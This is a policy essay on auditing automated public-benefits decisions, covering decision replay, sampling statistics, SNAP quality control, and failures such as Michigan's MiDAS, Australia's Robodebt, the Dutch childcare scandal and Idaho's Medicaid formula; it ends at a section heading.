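Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep parts of their products secret. A competitor could copy their code or model weights. Detailed security settings could help an attacker, and logs from a shared service might contain another customer's data. Applicants could also learn how to avoid being flagged for fraud. Bicakci raises a similar concern that grant applicants who knew exactly how a model scored proposals could write for the model instead of improving their research.

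This last argument is much weaker for eligibility rules. The law sets the income limit, and a household that knows the limit does not cheat by qualifying under it. Secrecy makes more sense for the threshold that triggers a fraud check, although the household still needs to know which facts the agency used against it.

Most of what an auditor needs doesn't reveal a trade secret, because the inputs, output, version number and time of each decision concern the agency's own cases. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often unnecessary, and that even experts can struggle to predict a program's behavior from its code. An auditor may learn more by running selected cases through the tool, which the vendor can allow without handing over the model.

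When an auditor does need the code or weights, an independent expert can inspect them on the vendor's premises and report the findings without publishing the details. The vendor can remove other customers' data first and publish a commitment in advance to show that it has not substituted a different version. It may still object that any inspection risks a leak. The agency can limit that risk with confidentiality terms and penalties, but it should not accept a contract that lets the vendor veto an audit. If the vendor insists, the agency can choose a simpler tool that its auditors are allowed to examine.

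## Auditing decisions after the fact

The parent who earns $2,700 a month wants to know why the agency refused the family food aid. Once staff suspect release 42, they also need to know which other households it affected. They can answer both questions from the same logs. They can find the other households by searching a few fields across all cases, but they need every detail of the parent's case to explain the denial.

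### Who does the auditing

| Who | Usual task | What they can do about an error |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker or supervisor | Explain one decision to the household | Correct that case |
| Appeal judge | Decide whether one decision was lawful | Order the agency to reverse it |
| Internal auditor | Find everyone affected by a fault | Report it to the agency's leaders |
| Inspector general | Test a program's spending, data and controls | Recommend repairs and the recovery of money |
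| State auditor | Check state agencies, often for the legislature | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| National audit office, such as GAO or the UK's National Audit Office | Check government programs for the national legislature | Publish findings and recommend changes |

In US food aid, a household generally has 90 days to request a hearing under 7 CFR 273.15. If a software release wrongly denies 600 households and 5% of them appeal, appeal judges will see 30 cases. The cases may be split among several judges, and each could correctly reverse a denial without learning about the other 29. An agency should therefore ask judges to tell its internal auditors whenever a decision turns on a wrong rule, table or setting. The auditors can then look for the 570 households that did not appeal.

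### Replaying one decision

A replay runs a past case again with the data, rules and model version used in the original decision. For decision 48213-07, the auditor retrieves the inputs from the decision log, which lists a household of three and two pay stubs for $1,350 from an employer that pays twice a month. The auditor then installs the versions recorded in the log, release 42 and income table 17, on a computer with no connection to the live system. Otherwise, the replay might send the parent another denial letter, or look up the parent's wages again and use November's figure instead of September's. The auditor also sets the computer's clock to 6 October, in case the software chooses rules by the computer's current date.

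The auditor reruns the case and compares the result of each step with the log. Here the replay gives an income of $2,700, a limit of $2,500 and a denial, all of which match the log.

A match shows that the log accurately records what the system did, but the decision may still be unlawful. To check the decision against the law, the auditor looks up the income limit in the official memo and finds that it is $2,900. The auditor then reruns the case with table 18. The parent passes the income test and the later tests that the system skipped, so the agency should have approved the application.

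| Does the replay match the log? | Was the decision lawful? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The denial was correct |
| Yes | No | The rules or tables were wrong, so other households may be affected |
| No | Yes | The log is incomplete, perhaps because a caseworker corrected a figure by hand |
| No | No | The log may show the wrong version, or someone may have altered the record |

Finally, the auditor records every difference, along with the versions and official documents used, so that someone else can repeat the replay.

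Reviewers can struggle to establish which policy applied on a given day. A lapse in federal funding disrupted food aid in November 2025, and some states calculated benefits using 50% or 65% of the normal maximum. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control (QC) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2026), a memo to states, excuses errors that came from using those reduced maximums, unless the household had received its full benefit by 30 November. To excuse an error, a reviewer must document which maximum the state used and which federal memo it followed, details the state could look up in a good change log.

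### When a replay isn't possible

A language model's answers vary, so an auditor has to rely on the stored output to know what the caseworker saw. Repeated runs can show whether that output was typical. If the same version flags the file in all of 20 runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it flags the file more than 86% of the time. If it flags the file in only three of the 20, the original flag was probably a fluke, and the agency should be reluctant to defend a decision that relied on it.

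If the vendor has retired the old version, the auditor should not use the new one in its place. A newer model might correctly find no discrepancy in a file that the old version flagged, but that would not explain why the old version flagged it. The auditor can use the stored output and any saved results from test cases, then ask a caseworker who has not seen the flag to decide the case from the original documents. If the agency did not store the output either, it cannot show what influenced the first decision. It should then decide the case afresh and not treat its missing records as evidence against the household.

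An old rules engine is easier to replace. An auditor can do the arithmetic for one case by hand. Two payments of $1,350 make $2,700, which is below the $2,900 limit. If there are thousands of cases, a programmer can write a short program that applies the official limits.

The appeal itself may also need auditing. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nevada planned to use a Google tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommends a decision. The tool reportedly cut the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes. Officials stressed that a person would review every decision. To check that review, an auditor would need separate entries for the tool's recommendation and the referee's decision, as in the original case.

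### Finding everyone affected

Suppose the fictional agency discovers the fault after 15 working days. By then it has made 30,000 decisions, including 6,600 denials, and 600 of those denials were wrongful. An auditor who draws 50 denials at random has about a 99% chance of including at least one wrongful denial:

1 − (6,000 / 6,600)^50 ≈ 0.99

A random sample of 50 of the agency's 6,600 denials would typically contain four or five wrongful ones. If the auditor found five, the best estimate would be 660 wrongful denials in total, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 220 to 1,440. The agency would know that it had a serious problem, but it would have identified only five of the households it needed to pay.

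To find all 600, the auditor searches the decision log for every entry that meets these conditions:

- the system denied the application because income was over the limit
- release 42 made the decision
- the household had three people
- its monthly income was above $2,500 and no more than $2,900

The auditor should test the search before relying on it. The list should include the parent's case and contain 40 denials for each working day. Its total should also be close to the rise in denials, which is 600 here because the agency denied 6,600 applications in 15 days and would normally deny 6,000. In real data, chance alone could easily move that difference by 100 or more either way, but a list of 200 names would be a sign that the search had missed people.

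This search works only if the auditor already knows what went wrong. A slower method is to run all 30,000 applications through the correct rules and list every outcome that changes. At a tenth of a second each, that would take 50 minutes. It would find the same 600 households, along with any others affected by an unsuspected second fault in release 42.

Neither method would find a household whose pay stub the software had misread, because both would use the same wrong figure. The agency needs to review original documents to find those households. Both methods would also miss people who saw the $2,500 limit on a screening page and never applied, and the agency needs a public announcement to reach them.

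### What a clean sample can prove

After correcting the fault, the agency will want evidence that its decisions are now accurate. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 at random and finding no errors would be just under 5%:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

An auditor who finds no errors in 299 randomly chosen cases can report, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. The number of clean cases needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the highest error rate the auditor will accept. To support a rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 clean cases. If the sample contains one error, the auditor needs 473 cases to support a rate below 1%.

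An error rate just below 1% could still mean almost 300 wrong decisions in 30,000. The result also applies only to the group the auditor sampled. When the agency denies 20% of applications, a random sample of 299 decisions contains only about 60 denials. Finding no errors in those 60 supports a wrongful-denial rate below about 5%. To support a rate below 1%, the auditor would need to find no errors in a sample of 299 denials.

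The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 299 apparently clean cases support an error rate below 2%.

### Correction, back payment and notice

The agency should restore the correct table before contacting anyone, because a household that reapplied under release 42 would be denied again. Staff should then run the remaining eligibility tests for the 600 households, without making them apply again, and log a correction for each wrongful denial. If a file contains enough information to calculate what the household should have received, staff have no reason to ask for more pay stubs.

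Under 7 CFR 273.17, a state must restore food aid that a household lost through the agency's error, generally for no more than 12 months back. A household affected by a fault that went unnoticed for two years could permanently lose part of what it was owed, though the limit would not matter for a fault that lasted 15 days. If each of the 600 households should have received $250 a month and the agency takes two months to pay, it owes them $300,000. Staff should calculate each month separately. For example, if the parent got a raise to $3,100 in November, the family would be owed benefits for October only.

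The notice should state that the agency made a mistake, give both the incorrect limit and the correct one, show how staff calculated the payment, and explain how to appeal the amount. The agency also needs to correct any information it passed on. Children in households that receive SNAP qualify for free school meals, so a wrongful denial may have kept the family's children from getting those too.

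The number of households that have received their money is a better measure of whether the matter can be closed than the sending of the 600 letters. If 560 households have been paid and the post office has returned the other 40 letters, the agency still has 40 households to pay.

### How food aid quality control works

States audit their SNAP decisions each month by drawing one random sample of active cases, which are households receiving benefits, and another of negative cases, in which the state denied, suspended or terminated benefits. eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires a state with at least 60,000 active households to review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to use the size of the sample to challenge its error rate. A state with at least 5,000 negative cases a month must review at least 800 a year, or 680 on the same condition. Reviewers cannot replace a difficult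 case with an easier one.

Federal staff then check part of each state's work. In large states, their targets are 400 active cases and 160 negative ones, according to eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*. For an active case, they can interview the household by phone or investigate in person. For a negative case, they check whether the file has enough documentation to support the state reviewer's conclusion. A state that disagrees with a federal finding has 20 days to request arbitration, and the arbitrator then has 20 days to decide. States review about 50,000 households a year nationwide, and USDA re-reviews about half of them, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*.

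The active sample produces the payment error rate, and the negative sample produces the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which measures how often the state's decision was incorrect or did not follow the required procedures. The national CAPER for fiscal 2024 was 43.81%, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). An inadequate notice can count as an error even when the household did not qualify, so this figure is not the share of households that were eligible.

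If release 42 ran for all of October, the fictional agency would wrongly deny 840 of 9,240 applications. Assuming the agency had no terminations that month, a monthly sample of 67 negative cases would include about six of these denials. State reviewers would have a good chance of catching the fault if they looked up the official limit. If they accepted the limit in the file, they would mark all six denials as correct. Federal staff would recheck only one or two of the six, and the file would appear to support the state's conclusion.

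The rules for the negative sample exclude applications that people withdrew and cases that a state closed because the household's approved period of benefits had expired. If a faulty renewal system let eligible households' benefits expire, the official measure could miss them.

### Why wrongful denials carry no cost penalty

The 2025 law bases a state's share of benefit costs on its payment error rate. That rate measures wrong amounts as a share of benefits paid, so it excludes households that received nothing. The table compares this rate with the error rate for denials and terminations. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reported the payment figures for South Dakota, Utah and Missouri.

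| State | Payment error rate, fiscal 2025 | CAPER, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | About 2.5% | 7.07% |
| Utah | Below 6% | 67.15% |
| Missouri | 8.7% | 22.22% |
| Michigan | 9.89% | 49.83% |
| Florida | 12.97% | 54.99% |

The data in the two columns are a year apart, so the comparison is approximate. Still, Utah qualifies to pay nothing toward benefits after a year in which reviewers found errors in two-thirds of its sampled denials and terminations. Missouri had a much lower CAPER but faces a 10% share of benefit costs.

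One can reasonably object to using CAPER to set a financial penalty, because it combines wrongful denials with paperwork errors and does not measure how much money a household lost. To estimate that loss, reviewers would have to investigate the finances of people who no longer have any reason to cooperate. A state can still publish its wrongful denials without attaching a penalty to them.

Georgia's SNAP payment error rate is 15.21%, and its Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) for fiscal 2024 was 82.30%, the highest in the country. In *SNAP Recommendations*, a letter to the state's human services department, state representative Marvin Lim (2026) asked the department to report CAPER for each district, denials by reason, and wrongful denials found by reviewers alongside the payment error rate. He also asked for the share of terminated households that return within 30, 60 or 90 days, which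 is useful because many of those that return within a month were probably eligible all along.

The department told Lim that it based its payment error rate on 80 to 100 cases out of about 700,000. That is probably the monthly sample, since 1,020 cases a year is 85 a month. Lim found that the agency had caused every sampled error involving missing reports by approving households whose required reports were absent or incomplete. The department planned to stop using those reports and hold more full renewals instead. Lim suggested fixing the agency's mistake before giving every household more paperwork, which is sensible if the sample is representative.

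### The Ohio and Georgia reviews

USDA's inspector general has been reviewing food aid data in the ten states with the most participants. Its *Evaluation of Ohio's Use of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) covers 917,353 households that received $2.8 billion in fiscal 2024. Analysts ran 19 tests on 15.2 million records, each covering one person for one month. They found anomalies in more than 17,000 households and questioned $13.3 million in benefits, or about 0.5% of the total.

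| Test | Records | Amount questioned | What a state said about such records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits above the maximum for the household's size | 122,509 | $8,852,887 | Ohio had left some people out of the file, which may have made households look smaller |
| Address outside the state | 15,822 | $4,040,742 | In Georgia, some may belong to people who moved out of the state and had their cases closed |
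| Duplicate Social Security number | 1,846 | $213,814 | In Ohio, an address change creates a second record |
| Match with a list of deaths | 536 | $154,294 | Ohio's subscription to the list had lapsed for four months |
| Birth date in the future, or age over 110 | 103 | $54,076 | Ohio's system had let staff enter wrong dates |

The tests found real weaknesses, including the lapsed subscription. But the report defines an anomaly as something that "may or may not represent actual errors," and the analysts did not investigate individual cases to find out. Two-thirds of the questioned money came from the household-size test, so the people missing from Ohio's file could have greatly affected the result. The analysts had checked that the file's total benefits matched published figures, but that check would not show whether the file listed every household member.

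The USDA Office of Inspector General was less careful in its press release, which called the $13.3 million "potential SNAP fraud." The tests could not distinguish a stolen identity from a staff typing error, because both can produce a wrong birth date.

The first estimate for Ohio was $59.7 million, according to a POLITICO article reproduced in Global Food Institute's *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* (2026). Ohio objected that the analysts had requested insufficient data and had not followed proper audit procedures. One test had flagged children in households with no adult, although children can receive food aid when their parents are ineligible. The final report dropped that finding because Ohio's file had excluded ineligible parents. Ohio also disputed the lower figure. Its responses implied that at least 93% of the original amount was not fraud, which would leave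 at most about $4 million in question.

In Georgia, the first estimate was about $280 million, and a former USDA employee told POLITICO that it fell by around 95% after the state responded. Georgia argued that the analysts had misread supplemental payments as errors. The inspector general, John Walk, replied that preliminary figures are part of an "iterative process" and that calling the discussions disputes mischaracterized them. By late July, his office had not finished the Georgia review.

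Walk reasonably argues that auditors should show early findings to the agency and revise them, and the corrections in Ohio are evidence that this process worked. But the size of the revisions suggests that the analysts should have checked a sample of each kind of anomaly before putting a dollar figure on it. USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2026) did this in a separate data project, asking some states to review a sample of each type of flag and report how well the flags worked.

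The federal agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations for Ohio and said the state would recover benefits only where appropriate. Ohio planned to run similar tests quarterly from July 2026. None of the 19 tests could detect an error like release 42's, because the file contained only households that had received benefits.

The USDA Office of Inspector General postponed part of its California review because the state could not supply its participant data in time, according to *Evaluation of California's Use of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Administrative Funds* (2025). An agency can avoid this kind of delay by rehearsing a full data export and documenting what each field means and which people the file leaves out.

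### Audits of algorithms and automated help

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies. It checked their governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had problems that included weak control over performance, possible bias and inadequate protection against unauthorized access. The audit tested how well agencies managed their algorithms, which is different from checking whether individual decisions were right.

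Wisconsin's Legislative Audit Bureau examined a tool that decided part of an unemployment claim. During the pandemic, the state had a backlog of 770,000 claims and worked with Google to train a model on past decisions. Staff placed a hold on a claim when they could not immediately verify someone's eligibility, and the model either removed the hold or left it for a person to review. Ho and colleagues recount that officials said the model cleared the backlog in a month and never denied benefits. The head of the unemployment division said it had "made no mistakes."

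The auditors found that the state had tested the model before using it but had no adequate procedures for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. The projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% during the six months of use. If those rates applied to the 169,257 holds the tool removed, it made between about 9,300 and 45,400 errors. Ho and colleagues caution that the rates are hard to compare with the 29% to 33% error rate in federal reviews of unemployment decisions, because the federal measure includes procedural faults such as poor explanations. The agency resisted the call for continued testing, apparently because it thought that testing meant retraining the model, although an agency can test a model every week without changing it.

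An older series of audits tested people and software together. In 1978 a congressional committee asked GAO to test the taxpayer phone line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In GAO's first test, which was small, staff answered 87% of questions correctly. The IRS often criticized the design of later tests. In 1988 it started its own program of test calls, which GAO checked and found reliable. By 2023, the IRS reported 90.4% accuracy.

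In 1989 the IRS tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but GAO pointed out that the IRS had not considered whether staff had used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the project without further testing. Similarly, a benefits agency would need a log of which flags caseworkers had opened before it could attribute a fall in errors to a case-reading tool.

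### Evaluation as due process

The US Constitution's due process guarantee requires fair procedures before the government takes away benefits a person is receiving. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh three factors: (1) the person's interest, (2) the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of extra safeguards, and (3) the government's interest, including cost. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that has never measured its error rate cannot assess the second factor, so adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process.

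Ho and colleagues also argue that appeals do little to improve a system's overall accuracy. A judge can correct the parent's denial without asking why the agency released software it had not tested on eligibility cases. They draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in the 1970s that due process should include managing the quality of all decisions. Testing release 42 on one day's past applications would have been an easy additional safeguard.

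Courts have not required agencies to evaluate their benefits systems in lawsuits over those systems. In the federal case over Michigan's unemployment system, judges focused on the notices that claimants received. A federal court came closer in a Missouri case, where understaffing made it almost impossible for some food aid applicants to complete a required interview and the state denied them for missing it. The court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance, including how quickly it answered calls and whether it could offer interviews.

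One objection is that requiring evaluation only for AI would favor bad manual systems. Missouri's phone lines failed people without any AI, and no comprehensive federal program tests the accuracy of state benefits phone lines as the IRS tests its own. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend matching testing to the stakes, allowing small pilots with safeguards, and emphasizing monitoring of systems in use over long reviews beforehand. An agency that has never measured its human decisions could start while it introduces the new tool.

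Ho and colleagues' case is stronger as policy than as a prediction of what judges will require. They concede that courts generally hesitate to order agencies to conduct evaluations, and a judge could reasonably find that a clear notice and a prompt hearing are enough. Relying more on later monitoring also means that households bear the errors that occur before anyone detects them. Staff can test a change to income rules on past cases in an afternoon, so the agency should do that before making the change.

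## What past failures show about records and accountability

A log, alarm or audit makes an agency accountable only if someone keeps the record, someone outside the team running the system sees it, and someone with authority acts on it. This process broke down at a different point in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Idaho, so a better log would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

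### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a suit by five claimants. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits people had claimed. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper mail had 14.

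MiDAS treated a missing answer as proof of deliberate fraud. It also found fraud whenever a claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not assess intent. MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person didn't pay, it had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could take money from their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

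The agency had a fairly good record of who or what had made each decision. Every case passed through stages such as "pending fact finding" and "determination issued," and the word "batch" beside a stage meant the software had changed it. An agency witness testified in court that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five. But the log had "batch" beside the key stages, which had changed within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

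Claimants' notices explained why the unemployment agency thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had lied. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better to the people it accused, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Government Technology reported that officials refused to say how MiDAS had produced so many false accusations. Some clues came from appeal rulings and from internal records the agency had to release under freedom of information law.

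People inside the agency had more information. Fraud cases rose sharply as soon as MiDAS started and reached nearly 27,000 by the following year, according to a memo described by Metro Times. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The same audit found that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases.

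The agency also received direct warnings. According to a later *Cahoo* opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, had recommended against the rules MiDAS used to find fraud. He testified that his advice "went unheeded," but the evidence did not establish which director had received it. Staff later told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. She had the automated decisions switched off around August 2015, almost two years after they began. When a federal official warned her that September that software was not allowed to make fraud determinations, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules.

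More detailed logs would probably have made little difference, because the agency already had the numbers it needed. It lacked a routine check of whether each person had meant to deceive. If 85% of the findings were wrong, checking ten random cases would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least five mistakes, as long as the reviewers did not rely on the agency's own decision rules.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

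The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from the agency's first review, which covered fewer than half of the cases.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, reported in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
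| Final review: total | 62,784 | About 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that the 93% reversal rate came from a review of some of them. The exact count was 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), an article in a union newspaper. The later figures are official figures from Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 70% reversal rate is a weighted average of the two groups in the final review and represents about 44,000 reversals.

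The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they didn't qualify for but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings were still wrong, and such a finding could turn a $7,095 debt into one of more than $35,000.

The often-repeated figure of 40,000 wrongly accused people also needs qualification. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) used "about 40,000" for everyone whose case was under review, including people who had committed fraud. The final review raised that total to 49,910. Some people had more than one case, so the agency's published figures do not show how many people it falsely accused.

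The final review also shows how little an agency can learn from appeals alone. Claimants had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals but had not challenged the other 62,784, or 93%. Many people did not learn of the accusation until after the 30-day deadline, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

### What Michigan's claimants won

Michigan settled a first federal lawsuit in early 2017, agreeing to suspend collections under the automated system and review the fraud findings. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement codified practices the agency had adopted after August 2015. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer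 identified.

Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, then declared its findings "null and void" in September after reading the information he had submitted. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that he and others could seek damages from the state. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists a $20 million settlement in their case. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, gives a figure of $75 million, which also includes a separate class action over improper collections.

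In June 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the officials in charge, Geskey and Moffet-Massey, did not have to pay because the remaining claimants had not shown that the agency's procedures violated any clearly established law. Better logs could not have changed that result, since the question was what the law clearly required at the time.

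### Australia's Robodebt

Michigan's agency had a policy called income spreading, which let staff divide a claimant's total earnings evenly across a period if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible details of weekly earnings. Australia based a national debt collection program, known as Robodebt, on the same idea.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person could not explain why, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as actual fortnightly earnings. For example, if a student earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13, the system would spread the A$13,000 over the whole year. It would then count A$500 in unreported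 earnings for every fortnight on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

A decision log would have shown this error on its first day, since the same A$500 would have appeared 26 times in a row. But the averaging was already known, because it was the policy. The main fault was that the law did not allow the government to create debts this way. In late 2014, before the program began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave written advice that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said that no change in the law was needed.

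In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not rely on them. In August 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft opinion, but the department never asked the firm to finalize it. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

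In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal." It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. That investigation was the best early chance for an outsider to stop the program, and it failed partly because the people who held the legal advice were not candid about it. A rule requiring departments to publish legal advice on automated debts might have solved that problem, but a more complete log of each debt would not have.

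The records did affect how much the victims received. The government announced in 2020 that it would refund A$721 million, and a class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. The judge had then seen little evidence that senior officials knew the program was unlawful. The royal commission later uncovered documents about what officials had been told. These documents had not stopped the program, but the claimants' lawyers used them to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the 2021 settlement.

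### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. For years it demanded the whole benefit back from families that had made small mistakes, such as failing to prove they had paid their own share of the costs. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the administration used a risk model to choose applications for staff to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff had no information about why the model had scored a case as high-risk. A record of each factor's effect on the score would have exposed the use of nationality sooner, if anyone outside the administration had been able to read it. It would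 have done less to limit the harm from the harsh repayment rules, which also hurt families the model never selected. The country's highest administrative court accepted those rules until 2019.

In a March 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, one of the administration's lawyers, wrote that it had wronged a group of about 300 parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received some pages that were almost completely blacked out, and judges had ruled on appeals without seeing all the relevant documents. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice.

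The poor records made compensation much harder. The state had no reliable list of the families it had harmed, so it had to ask people to come forward and then examine each case. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the government has recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims. Those who qualified received at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. The fictional agency in the release 42 example could find all 600 households with one search. The Dutch faults were more varied, so no single search would have found every victim, but a log of each repayment demand and the reason for it would have given officials a much better starting point.

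The administration did keep a list of more than 270,000 people with signs of possible fraud. Many entries had little evidence behind them, and people did not know they were on the list. Keeping unproven suspicions on record can harm people, so an agency should record how each suspicion was resolved and delete those it cannot support.

### Idaho's Medicaid budget formula

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, is better evidence that access to a record can change the outcome. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community, and a formula set each person's annual budget. Around 2011 many budgets fell sharply. When families asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret.

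The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012, and a federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula. It was a spreadsheet the state had built from past spending records, after discarding about two-thirds of them because of missing or implausible entries. The state's own tests had found differences between regions that nobody could explain, and the plaintiffs' expert found basic statistical flaws in the formula. In 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. The case covered about 4,000 people.

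The expert could not have found the flaws without the formula and the data behind it, and the judge relied on those flaws in the ruling. A public change log would probably have revealed them years earlier, since it would have contained the discarded records and the regional test results. Without one, families needed a four-year lawsuit and a legal organization willing to pay for it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2015 appeal ruling in the case as one of several examples of governments failing to provide due process when they use algorithms.

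### The evidentiary-rights study

Stewart looked for the same pattern in a larger set of cases. Stewart distinguished between an explanation of why an organization made a decision and evidence that lets people check whether it was right. For example, a person whose denial letter gives "income over limit" as the reason has an explanation, but needs the wage record, the limit and its source to check the decision.

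Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in fields that included employment, housing, policing and government benefits. The cases came from about 800 search results in legal databases, published actions by US regulators, and collections kept by journalists, academics and advocacy groups. Each case had to involve an algorithm that played a material part in a harmful decision, a formal challenge, and either a documented outcome or enough history to classify.

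Access counted as "full" if the challengers obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. It was "partial" if they saw outputs or patterns but not the inputs or logic, and "none" if the system stayed opaque. Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a court judgment, an injunction or a formal finding by a regulator.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
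|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six challenges that failed despite full access to evidence were suits against online platforms, which US law shields from liability for much of what their users post. Detailed explanations seemed to make little difference. Among cases with access, 94% succeeded both when the organization had given a detailed explanation and when it had given none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost, although four cases are too few to prove much.

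In Stewart's government benefits category, all 20 resolved cases with access succeeded, compared with one of the three without access. But the category is broad. It includes British exam grades and visa applications, and counts the Post Office's Horizon software twice because there were two court rulings.

These results cannot show that access caused the successes, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. A strong case may persuade a judge both to order disclosure and to rule for the plaintiff. Defendants may also settle because they fear what disclosure would reveal.

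The way Stewart chose and coded the cases adds to the problem. The study took regulators' cases from published consent decrees, larger settlements and formal findings, so it would have missed most unsuccessful investigations. Government agencies usually have the power to demand evidence, so this method added many cases with both access and success. In borderline cases, Stewart coded access as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and as none if their claims were general. People with specific claims are more likely to win for reasons other than access.

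One researcher did all of the coding. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access 94% of the time, which is evidence that the coding was consistent but not that it was accurate. The text describes the challengers as having access in three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but the appendix lists them as having none. Depending on which is correct, the success rate without access is either one in 11 or one in 14, so the overall pattern holds.

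Timing is a more serious problem. Stewart codes Robodebt as a success with full access, citing the 2023 royal commission, but the government had already conceded in 2019 that the debts were unlawful. Most of the access came after that concession and so can't have caused it. The only success without access, over California's unemployment fraud checks, came from public anger and pressure from legislators.

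Stewart argues for a right to evidence on the grounds that people should lose a challenge because the evidence is against them, not because they couldn't get it. This is a sound argument about fairness, and it doesn't depend on these statistics. It would hold even if access had only a small effect on who wins.

### Unread logs and overburdened claimants

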